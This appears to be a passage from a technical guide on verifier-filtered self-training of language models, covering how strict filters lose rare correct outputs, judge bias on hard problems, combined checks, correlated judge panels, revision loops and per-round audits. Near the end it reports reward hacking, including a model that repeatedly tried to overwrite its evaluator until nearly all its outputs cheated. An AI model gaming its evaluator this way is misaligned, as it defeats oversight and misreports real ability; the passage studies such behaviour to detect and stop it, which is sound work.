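The "best result" in Yang and colleagues' proof is the highest average reward, and the reward comes from the verifier. More data therefore brings the model closer to producing what the verifier scores highly, including any errors. Growing the data can also weaken the protection that a shared pool provides, because if each round adds twice as many outputs as the last, the newest outputs make up more than half of the pool. In the takeover example, 78% of outputs would be correct after five rounds of this doubling, compared with 81% when every round adds the same amount. Growing the data makes sense when the verifier is accurate and random error is the main problem, but it can't replace trusted examples when the verifier has a consistent bias.

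## How strict filters lose rare correct behaviour

A filtering loop can drive out correct outputs in the same way that it spreads errors. If the verifier accepts one kind of correct output less often than another, the first becomes rarer relative to the second with every round and may eventually disappear from the training data. Solutions to hard problems and unusual solutions to ordinary problems are most at risk, because the model seldom produces them and verifiers often reject a larger share of them.

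### How a correct behaviour disappears

Suppose that a share q of the model's outputs on a task are of some rare correct kind, that the verifier accepts a fraction T_r of that kind, and that the model makes N independent attempts. Each attempt yields an accepted example with probability qT_r, so the chance that at least one reaches the training set is

1 − (1 − qT_r)^N

The next table gives this chance for a kind that makes up 0.5% of outputs.

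| Attempts | Verifier accepts all of them | Accepts 90% | Accepts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 20% | 7% |
| 200 | 63% | 59% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 78% |

Rare correct behaviour is often lost before filtering, because the model may never produce it. If the behaviour appears in 0.5% of attempts, 200 attempts produce no example 37% of the time. A strict verifier increases the loss by rejecting some of the examples that do appear. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the developer needs about 600 attempts if the verifier accepts every correct example, and about 2,000 if it accepts 30% of them.

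Differences in acceptance rates also compound over training rounds. If the verifier accepts 90% of one kind of correct output and 30% of another, the ratio of the second kind to the first falls by a factor of 3 each round, and by a factor of 27 over three rounds. In the next example, the initial outputs are 18% correct solutions by a common method, 2% correct solutions by an unusual one, and 80% wrong solutions. The verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs, and each new model exactly reproduces the mix it was trained on.

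| Rounds completed | Common method | Unusual method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 2.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 65.3% | 2.4% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Accuracy rises from 20% to over 99%, which hides the loss of the unusual method. Its share even grows in the first round, because the filter removes so many wrong outputs. But after three rounds, a training set of 1,000 outputs would contain about four examples of it, and after five rounds, fewer than one on average.

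In this idealised loop, a behaviour whose share reaches zero never returns, because each round only multiplies the old share. A real model may keep some of an ability that is missing from one training set, but the loop can't reinforce the behaviour until it appears in a training set again. If the model has stopped producing it, restoring it requires examples from outside the loop or a training method that makes the model explore.

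A stricter threshold usually widens the gap between common and rare kinds of correct output. In the worked example from the section on thresholds, wrong outputs scored 0 on average and correct ones scored 2. Suppose a rare kind of correct output averages only 1, with the same spread.

| Threshold | Ordinary correct outputs accepted | Rare correct outputs accepted | Relative loss of the rare kind in three rounds |
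|---|---|---|---|
| Youden | 84% | 50% | 5-fold |
| Equal costs | 62% | 24% | 16-fold |
| Fivefold cost | 31% | 7% | 98-fold |

### Judges reject more correct answers on hard problems

Language-model judges reject correct solutions more often when problems are hard. Zhou, Xu and colleagues studied how judges behave without reference answers. They sorted 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and logic into four equal groups by difficulty, then examined GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct solutions from each group. According to figures from Gupta and Joshi, GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. Two reasoning models and judges from other model families showed the same trend. For most judges, the share of wrong solutions they caught did not vary consistently with difficulty.

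This happens partly because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers. Its own answer is more often wrong on hard problems, and it then rejects correct solutions that disagree with it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems. Stronger judges helped surprisingly little. On hard maths problems, the average of T and 1 − F levelled off at around 0.65 even as judges got better at solving problems. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models can solve many more of the problems, so these errors probably now occur mainly on harder tasks.

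Correct attempts are rare on hard tasks, and the judge accepts a smaller share of them than on easy tasks. If 2% of attempts at a hard task are correct and the judge accepts 51% of those, eight attempts have an 8% chance of producing an accepted correct solution. If the judge accepted correct attempts at the same rate as in the easiest group, the chance would be 15%.

Weighting votes by a verifier's scores can also lose rare correct answers. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 441 hard geometry problems. At least one solution had the right answer for 68.9% of the problems, but a vote weighted by a trained verifier's scores chose the right answer for only 38.0%. The vote did particularly badly when only one or two solutions had the right answer.

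Some of these rare correct answers may come from unsound reasoning and not be worth keeping. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 audit one solution with the right answer for each of 195 problems, without telling it which answers were right. It judged the reasoning sound in 12 cases and unsound in 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter model working on problems well beyond its usual ability, so this is an extreme case. Still, if the goal is sound reasoning, a developer should check the reasoning behind rare correct answers before adjusting the filter to keep more of them.

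### More tests, fewer hard problems

The most detailed training evidence comes from Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programs from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the problems and tests. This is distillation, not self-training, but the filter works the same way. In the main comparisons, each training set combined 70,000 of these programs with the same 70,000 public ones. The results are averages over three random seeds and, in most cases, six programming benchmarks.

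| Change | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Requiring two tests instead of one | +3 |
| Requiring three or four tests instead of two | Negative |
| Tests aimed at edge cases instead of minimal tests | +3 |
| Tests written to tell candidate programs apart, instead of edge-case tests | +1 |
| More hard problems and fewer easy ones | +6 |

The second required test removed faulty programs, but further tests hurt performance. To find out why, Gureja and colleagues had another language model rate the difficulty of the remaining problems. Each additional required test removed a larger share of the hard problems than of the easy ones. The researchers then compared a training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems to one with 20% hard and 40% easy. Both sets included programs that failed up to 40% of their tests. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher.

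Faulty tests are a likely reason that strict filters lose hard problems. Suppose a correct program has a 90% chance of passing each model-written test on an easy problem but only a 70% chance on a hard one, because the model makes more mistakes when writing tests for hard problems. If the tests err independently, a filter that requires programs to pass all four tests accepts 66% of correct programs on the easy problem and 24% on the hard one. Requiring at least three passes would raise those rates to 95% and 65%.

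Gureja and colleagues also relaxed their filter, trying thresholds from 10% to 100% of tests passed, and the best results mostly came from 60% to 80%. But the benefit depended on the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% lowered the score by 0.5 points with minimal tests and raised it by 1 point with the tests aimed at edge cases. A program that fails a minimal test is more likely to be badly wrong than one that fails one of several demanding tests, which may be correct or nearly so.

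Programmers also wrote new tests for 300 of the programs. Of the 100 that had failed the minimal model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Some of these may still be wrong, but the filter was probably discarding many correct programs.

Correctness still matters. For 41,000 problems that each had a mostly passing program and a mostly failing one, training on the passing programs gave 3 points more than training on the failing ones. This comparison held the problems fixed, whereas a stricter filter usually changes both the quality of the programs and which problems remain. The experiments on the number of tests and thresholds can't fully separate these two effects.

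### Coverage after self-training

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. It can fall while accuracy on a single attempt rises, because a model can get better at tasks it usually solves but stop solving tasks it used to solve only occasionally.

A model can lose rare correct behaviour even when the verifier makes no errors. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* used an exact interpreter to check short programs that transform text. After two rounds of self-training, the model solved more tasks within eight attempts than before, but fewer within 64.

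| Tasks | 8 attempts, before | 8 attempts, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The reversal appeared in all four repeats of the training. Going from 8 to 64 attempts on the easier tasks added 22 points for the original model and only 8.5 for the trained one. Training on correct outputs had shifted probability from rare solutions to common ones, so a verifier that wrongly rejects rare outputs would add to a loss that occurs anyway.

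The paper also cites a counterexample from earlier work. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks, with measures to keep the model exploring, raised coverage at every number of attempts, and the trained model solved problems that the original model never solved. The filtering loop had no such measures and ran for only two rounds.

A self-generated verifier can do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models were trained with reinforcement learning on their own majority answers. Across the three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% from unsolved to solved, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

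How the accepted outputs are used also matters. On hard questions, *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared fine-tuning on all correct solutions with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. Preference training scored 4.8 points higher on a single attempt but 11 points lower on coverage at eight attempts.

Filtering doesn't always reduce coverage. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had Qwen3-4B write five programs per problem, showing it the earlier ones each time and asking for a different approach. They then trained the model on each program as if it had written that program independently. Without any filter, this raised coverage at 100 attempts by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three programming benchmarks. In a separate test on held-out problems, they compared this method with a version that kept only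 the programs that passed their tests.

| Benchmark | Programs kept by the filter | Coverage at 100 attempts, unfiltered | Filtered | Single attempt, unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 67% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| MBPP+ | 62% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 65.1% | 67.1% |
| DS-1000 | 28% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 32.0% | 33.6% |

The filter improved single-attempt accuracy on all three benchmarks by more than chance could easily explain. Coverage changed that clearly only on DS-1000, where the filter also improved it. So removing wrong programs needn't narrow what a model can do, even when the filter discards most of the data and nothing replaces it. But the experiment covered only one round with one random seed. The filter also used the benchmarks' own test suites (extended ones for two of the three), which probably reject few correct programs. The experiment therefore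 provides little evidence about verifiers that reject rare solutions more than common ones.

### When rejecting correct outputs is nearly free

These results fit the single-round experiment in which hiding three quarters of the correct programs did almost no harm. In that experiment, every problem kept the same number of examples, and the randomly hidden programs were interchangeable with their replacements.

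A real verifier breaks these conditions when it rejects every correct output for a task, or every output that uses a certain method or notation. This may barely lower the overall T. If hard tasks supply 2% of all correct outputs, and the verifier accepts half of these and 99% of the other correct outputs, T is still 98%.

A developer can accept a high false rejection rate on easy tasks because they have many similar correct outputs. On tasks with few correct outputs, a false rejection may remove the only correct example.

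### Ways to keep rare outputs, and what they cost

**More attempts at hard tasks.** *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* deals with this directly.

 

A 2024 paper found that a self-training loop with eight attempts per task produced little improvement because hard tasks dropped out of the training data. Making 64 or 128 attempts at those tasks increased the number of tasks in the training set and improved the model's results. Guiding the model's attempts also improved both, with less sampling.

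Theory also suggests that stricter filters require more attempts. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that the number of attempts needed to get at least one correct solution per task grows roughly in proportion to a measure of how poorly the starting model covers correct solutions. A verifier that accepts only a fraction T_r of correct solutions multiplies that number by about 1/T_r.

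Extra attempts also let in more wrong outputs. If 0.5% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 30% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones, 2,000 attempts produce about 3 accepted correct outputs and 20 accepted wrong ones. Heavy sampling on hard tasks is therefore useful only if the verifier is very reliable on those tasks.

Making attempts more varied can produce more correct solutions without increasing the number of attempts. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) injected random embeddings (the vectors that represent text inside a model) to vary a maths model's reasoning. On 32,737 problems that the model had solved at most once in four tries, this found a correct solution for 49.68%, compared with 23.75% for the same number of ordinary samples. Fine-tuning on the larger set of solutions gave results 1.66 points higher.

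A cap on the number of examples per task does nothing for a task with no accepted outputs. *DART-Math* (2024) therefore also tries to obtain at least one correct response for every problem. Any such quota needs a limit on attempts per task. *TailSFT* (2026) instead changes the balance during training, by skipping examples that the model already predicts much better than it did at the start.

The best threshold for hard tasks depends on how much more useful their correct outputs are than those from easy tasks, and that difference is uncertain. Gureja and colleagues gained 6 points by moving a fifth of the training set from easy problems to hard ones, but Yu and colleagues found that maths problems a model could already solve were about as useful as randomly chosen ones.

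In the worked example with normally distributed scores, suppose that 2% of attempts at hard tasks are correct, the model makes 50 attempts per task, and a false acceptance is five times as harmful as an ordinary false rejection.

| Value of a correct output on a hard task | Correct outputs accepted | Precision | Tasks with an accepted correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on other tasks | 4% | 90% | 4% |
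| Five times as high | 17% | 69% | 16% |

The more lenient threshold covers four times as many hard tasks, but nearly a third of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Most of the extra value comes from a task's first few correct outputs, so the developer can return to the stricter threshold once a task has them.

When a verifier is weak, weighting outputs by its verdicts may work better than removing the outputs it rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority-vote training with a verifier whose precision was only 25% to 39%. Using its verdicts to weight the votes improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using them as a hard filter made results worse.

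If a task has more accepted outputs than its cap allows, the developer can keep the ones that differ most. Comparing only their text may select outputs that differ just in wording. For programs, Fithian and colleagues compared syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and are unaffected by changes such as renamed variables.

Asking for different solutions lowers accuracy on single attempts. In Fithian and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy fell by about 2 points on two benchmarks and 6 on the third. The method also slows generation, because the model must finish each solution before starting the next. Of the nine models tested, the six with the least varied programs gained 2.8 to 21.5 points of coverage at 100 attempts, but the method did not help models whose programs were already varied.

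A trusted check can recover correct outputs that the verifier rejected, but on hard tasks a random sample of rejections contains few of them. Suppose 2% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts about half of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones. Only about 1% of its rejections are then mistakes, so a reviewer would have to label around 90 rejected outputs to find one.

Review is more efficient when it focuses on outputs that just missed the threshold, outputs with the right final answer that failed another check, and outputs in an unusual format or language. It is most valuable when it finds a fault that affects a whole type of output. For example, fixing a matcher that can't read a certain notation restores correct answers in that notation in all later rounds.

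### Detecting the loss

The easiest warning sign to track is the share of tasks in each difficulty band that have at least one accepted output, measured every round. If that share falls for hard tasks while the overall yield rises, the training set is narrowing. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) also counts the average number of unique correct solutions per task, which can reveal a loss of variety on tasks that stay in the set.

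These measures describe the training data, so the developer has to test the trained model separately. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, the average number of distinct correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, but the trained model's coverage at 64 attempts fell.

Coverage can be estimated by drawing M outputs for each task in a fixed test set and having a trusted check count the correct ones, c. The estimate for k attempts is the average over tasks of

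1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The value of k should be large. If a task's success rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, its chance of a correct output within eight attempts falls from 15% to 4%, but within 64 attempts it falls from 73% to 27%. With 200 tasks, 64 attempts each means generating and checking 12,800 outputs, so a developer may prefer to run this test only every few rounds.

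An average can hide losses on some tasks behind gains on others, so the developer should also list the tasks that only the previous model solved and those that only the new one solved. Some of these differences will be due to chance. A task with a 1% success rate has a 47% chance of being solved within 64 attempts, so an unchanged model tested twice would appear to lose it 25% of the time and gain it 25% of the time. When the loss is real, losses clearly outnumber gains, as in the majority-vote study, where 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% gained.

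Small samples can also make it look as if the model has lost an ability it still has. In the text-transformation experiments, the model solved none of the three to five tasks sampled from some task types, but it solved 5% to 38% of tasks of the same types in larger samples. Before concluding that a behaviour is gone, the developer should draw more samples on those tasks from both the current model and the original one. If only the original solves them, the developer can add its correct outputs back to the training set.

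## Combining cheap and expensive checks and auditing each round

Moving a threshold only trades one error for the other along a single ROC curve. A second check can improve that trade-off because it adds evidence that the first lacks. Doctors combine tests this way when they give everyone a cheap PSA blood test and reserve the more expensive biopsy for the cases that need it.

### Requiring both checks or either one

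Suppose two checks each accept 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. If an output has to pass both, T is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and F is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If passing either one is enough, an output fails only when both checks reject it, so T is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs at a base rate of 20%.

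| Rule | T | F | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 0.81 | 0.01 | 162 | 8 | 95% | 0.80 |
| One check only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Pass either | 0.99 | 0.19 | 198 | 152 | 57% | 0.80 |

Two checks reach the same F of 0.01 as the strict setting in the first section, but they accept 81% of the correct outputs instead of half.

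J is 0.80 for all three rules, so it can't be used to choose between them. By the cost rule, requiring both checks to pass is best at this base rate if a false acceptance is between a quarter and about 20 times as bad as a false rejection. If it is less than a quarter as bad, accepting when either check passes is better than requiring both.

Real checks often fail on the same outputs. If r is the correlation between their errors on wrong outputs, the chance that both accept a wrong output is F² + rF(1 − F). With a correlation of 0.5 on both wrong and correct outputs, requiring an output to pass both checks gives an F of 5.5%, a T of 85.5% and a precision of 80%, which is better than one check but well short of 95%. Multiplying the error rates from two separate audits therefore overstates how well the combination works, so the developer has to audit the combined rule itself.

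### Retesting acceptances or rejections

The second check needs to run on only some of the outputs. If an output must pass both checks, the developer retests only the 260 that the first check accepted, which can remove wrong outputs but can't recover correct ones it rejected. If passing either check is enough, the developer retests only the 740 that the first check rejected, which recovers correct outputs but lets in more wrong ones.

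Retesting rejected outputs is useful when many of them are correct. In the example, only 20 of the 740 rejected outputs are correct. The second check would recover 18 of those and let in 72 wrong ones, so only 20% of the added outputs would be correct. By contrast, 38.5% of the answers rejected by the answer matcher that *TinyV* audited were correct. For every 100 of those rejections, the same second check would recover about 35 correct answers and let in about 6 wrong ones, so 85% of the added answers would be correct.

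*TinyV* is a small language model that rechecks answers for this reason. Two larger language models relabelled the answers that the matcher had rejected, and a rejection counted as false only if both labelled the answer correct. A manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. Ordinary language in the answers caused most of the false rejections, followed by formatting and notation. Early in reinforcement learning, the matcher accepted no output for 50% of the problems, but by the larger models' labels only 35% had no correct output. Adding TinyV to the matcher raised success rates by up to 10% on a test set of answers that are hard to verify.

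For test suites and language-model judges, retesting acceptances is the better default. But tests written by language models often reject correct code, so whether to retest acceptances or rejections has to depend on the audit results.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for retesting accepted answers. In the study, six vision-language models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Answering again without seeing the first answer helped little, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

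Their method, MirageCheck, leaves rejections alone and retests each acceptance with the same model:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on.
3. In a fresh context, it answers that narrow question without seeing either of the original answers.
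4. It decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which one it had accepted. If the observation doesn't support the accepted answer, MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

On one of the five datasets, this cut F from 72.5% to 40.3% but raised the false rejection rate from 14.8% to 31.4%. J rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random would have lowered J to 0.11, so the gain didn't come only from accepting fewer answers. The method is still a weak verifier, and it needs about nine model calls per answer.

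### Sending uncertain outputs to a stronger check

A stronger check is most useful on outputs that the weaker one can't settle. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* proves that if the weaker check's scores are calibrated, there is an optimal policy with two thresholds. It rejects outputs that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to the stronger check.

The costs from the earlier section show why. Suppose the stronger check is always right and costs c per output. For an output with probability w of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − w) × C_FA, rejecting it costs w × C_FR, and checking it costs c. Checking is cheapest when w lies between

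c / C_FR and 1 − c / C_FA

As c rises, the two thresholds move together until they meet at C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR), the single cutoff from the section on thresholds. If a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection (C_FA = 5 × C_FR), they meet at 83%, when c is 0.83 × C_FR. For any larger c, the stronger check isn't worth using.

The next table applies this to the worked example with normally distributed scores, for 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct. A false rejection has a weight of 1 and a false acceptance has a weight of 5.

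| Cost of a strong check | Outputs to check | Strong checks | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% to 98% likely to be correct | 395 | 184 | 0.1 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 50% to 90% likely to be correct | 115 | 124 | 2 | 144 |
| No strong check | None | 0 | 62 | 5 | 163 |

Sending 115 outputs to the strong check takes more resources, but it doubles the number of correct outputs accepted and more than halves the number of wrong ones.

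Real scores are rarely calibrated, and they shift as the model changes. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* therefore also presents an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as it runs. The developer sets one target for the share of wrong outputs that the cheap check accepts on its own, and another for the share of correct outputs that it rejects on its own. When the strong check finds a wrong output that scored above the upper threshold, the algorithm raises that threshold. If the wrong output scored below it, the algorithm lowers the threshold slightly. The increases and decreases balance when the share of wrong outputs above the threshold equals the target. The algorithm uses correct outputs to adjust the lower threshold in the same way.

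The algorithm also sends a small random share of clear acceptances and clear rejections to the strong check. Otherwise, if nearly all of a model's outputs scored above the upper threshold, the developer would have almost no evidence of false acceptances. The developer can reuse these random checks for the audit, weighting each one by the inverse of its probability of selection.

In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, the system checked each digit as the model proposed it. Using the strong check every time solved 44.2% of puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 46% fewer strong checks (2.87 per puzzle), and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. The saving was smaller on the hardest competition maths problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when using the strong check every time. Neither experiment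 trained a model on the selected answers.

The paper proves that both error rates stay near their targets whatever outputs arrive, but the guarantee is loose for small datasets. If one in ten clear cases goes to the strong check, the largest term in the margin of error is about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. In practice, the error rates settled near their 15% targets. The guarantee covers only the average over all tasks, so the error rate on hard tasks can be higher.

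### Asking the same verifier several times

A developer without a second verifier can run the same one several times on each output and count the votes. This helps if the verdict varies between runs, but not if the verifier makes the same mistake every time.

In Lee and Liang's method, a model checks each of its own solutions in three stages. It guesses the question from the solution and compares the guess with the real one, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the solution is complete and correct. Each stage is repeated up to five times, and a single negative vote rejects the solution.

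With three stages of five votes each, a solution has to win all 15 votes. If the verifier accepts a correct solution 95% of the time and its votes are independent, the solution has only a 46% chance of passing. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts half the time almost never passes, but one that it accepts 99% of the time has an 86% chance. Requiring unanimous votes can therefore favour the most convincing errors over ordinary correct solutions.

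Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on maths and found that losing so many correct solutions matters less when there are more attempts to choose from. The scores are for two competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2025.

| Attempts per question | Votes per stage | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 63.7% | 41.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 60.3% | 41.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 61.0% | 44.7% |
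| 8 | 3 | 61.0% | 45.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 69.3% | 46.0% |

With one attempt per question, five votes did no better than one. With eight attempts, five votes gave the best scores, but nearly all of the advantage over three votes came from AIME, where one problem is worth about 3 points.

Asking different questions also seemed to help. When the model only judged whether each solution was correct, again with eight attempts and five votes, the average gain was 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for all three stages. The three-stage version also used four times as many calls and required three times as many positive votes, so the variety of questions may not explain the whole difference.

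Qi and colleagues labeled a solution correct if the share of positive votes reached a threshold, labeled it wrong if the share of negative votes did, and discarded it otherwise. Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate but left less training data. Gemma 3 12B solved 47.5% of the logic puzzles before training. After training, it solved 51.1% with a threshold of 0.6, 47.5% with a threshold of 0.8, and 53.6% with trusted labels.

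### Panels of judges that share errors

Panels of different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

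where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so a filter that required unanimity would still make mistakes. The panel was hardly better than its best member on this dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes when judges chose the better of two responses.

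Stronger judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company.

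Adding five small, weaker open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the number of effective independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier judges and 93.3% for the three strongest alone. On a set of safety questions, however, the mixed panel did best. The number of effective votes can't show which panel is most accurate, so Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose the voting rule.

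Weighting the votes helps mainly when the verifiers differ in quality. Kohli's judges had similar error rates, and established methods of weighting them recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky, in *Beyond Strict Verification*, combined 33 verifiers whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Their system, Weaver, weights each verifier by its estimated accuracy and chose answers much better than a plain average did. But their attempt to train a small Llama model on pairs of responses that Weaver had scored high and low failed, so a combination that picks answers well won't necessarily produce good training data.

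A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. In the game-building experiments, for example, a judge that compared each game with its brief would add more than a second launch test would.

### Revising until the verifier accepts

Some systems pass the verifier's explanation back to the model and let it revise a rejected output. Every revision gives a wrong output another chance to be accepted. If F is 10% and the verifier's errors are independent, a model that keeps producing wrong versions has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted in five tries.

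Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop of this kind on two of their medical datasets. By the fifth turn, the models had accepted at least one wrong answer in 75.9% to 98.5% of initially wrong cases, depending on the model. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points. Most of these false acceptances happened on the first turn, because the verifiers were lenient. Across all five datasets, later turns added 9 to 15 points to the share of initially wrong cases with a false acceptance. The loop corrected at most 6% of the wrong answers.

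Replacing the verifier with MirageCheck cut the average share with a false acceptance from 87.7% to 42.7%. The revisions then left accuracy at about 41%, where it started, instead of lowering it to 38.6% as they had with the original verifier.

Revision can work if the model is capable enough and the answers are easier to check. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on pairs that each contained a solution the model had rejected and its revision of that solution, which it had accepted. It reached 52.8% on the logic puzzles, close to the 53.6% it reached with trusted labels. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more, rising from 31.0% to 42.2%, but stayed further below its result with trusted labels (46.6%). The 1-billion-parameter version didn't improve.

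A developer who uses revision can reduce the risk by limiting the number of turns and giving the final version to a check that gave no feedback. The audit should also cover final versions separately, because F per verdict understates the chance that a wrong case eventually passes.

### Passing or stopping a whole batch

Even a good combination of checks can let too many errors through in a particular round. Manufacturers who buy parts in bulk face a similar problem, and they use acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a delivery. As the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains, a plan sets how many items to inspect and how many defects they can contain for the batch to pass. The chance of rejecting a good batch is called the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk.

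In a filtering loop, the batch is the set of accepted outputs, and a trusted check labels a random sample of it before training begins. Suppose the developer wants at least a 95% chance of stopping a batch in which 5% of the outputs are wrong. Several sampling plans can do this, but they differ in how often they stop a batch in which only 1% are wrong.

| Outputs labelled | Errors allowed | Stops a batch with 5% wrong | Stops a batch with 1% wrong |
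|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 95% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 95% | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 95% | 13% |
| 181 | 4 | 95% | 4% |

The smallest sample takes little labeling but stops many good batches. If every batch has 1% wrong outputs, it would stop at least one batch in five rounds 95% of the time, compared with 17% for the largest sample. A developer who gets used to ignoring false alarms could also miss a real problem, so the extra 122 labels are probably worth collecting.

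Mistakes by the trusted check cause false alarms too. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs, a perfect batch would fail the 59-item plan 70% of the time. A second reviewer can confirm each apparent error before it counts.

These plans treat all errors alike, so they can miss a rare but dangerous one. In the Countdown-Code experiments, harmful cheating examples made up about 1.2% of the training set. A random sample of 59 would contain no cheating examples 49% of the time. Finding at least one with 95% probability would take 249 labels, so a targeted search for known kinds of cheating is a better use of time. A sampling plan doesn't replace the full audit, which also covers rejected outputs.

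### A procedure for each round

The recommended procedure below combines these checks. It is based on the evidence so far, but no published experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. Generate outputs with the current model and run the complete set of checks on them.
2. Audit random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs in each difficulty band. Recalculate T and F for the combined rule, and sort the false acceptances by cause.
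3. Apply a sampling plan to the accepted set, and search it for known kinds of cheating.
4. If the set passes, train on it and keep a copy of the previous model.
5. Test the new model on a fixed set of held-out tasks, scoring its outputs with both the verifier and the trusted check.

If the strong check also decides borderline cases, the loop will select for errors that this check misses. The audit then needs a different trusted check, such as review by human experts, for at least part of the sample.

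The comparison in step 5 matters because the verifier's score can keep rising after real progress has stopped. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with reinforcement learning against a logic checker. The checker's score and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 they differed by 3.5 points out of 10. A clean audit in one round doesn't justify skipping the next, because cheating can reappear. In another study, a model's attempts to overwrite its evaluator failed at first and became less common, then returned and succeeded. By the end, the model cheated in 99.9% of its outputs and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

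What the developer does next depends on the pattern of errors.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise and the batch passes | Continue, and reset the threshold for the new base rate |
| F has risen, but correct outputs still score higher than wrong ones | Raise the threshold |
| One kind of error scores as high as correct outputs | Remove those examples and repair the verifier or add a different check |
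| The verifier rejects many correct outputs of one kind | Retest those rejections or fix the fault that causes them |
| The verifier's score rises while the trusted score falls | Stop, return to the last good model and repair the verifier |
| The trusted score has stopped rising although the verifier is still accurate | Stop, or add harder tasks or trusted examples |

Raising the threshold is the wrong response to an error that always passes, even though it is the easiest one. The verifier would reject more correct outputs, so the error would make up a larger share of the accepted data, which helps it spread.

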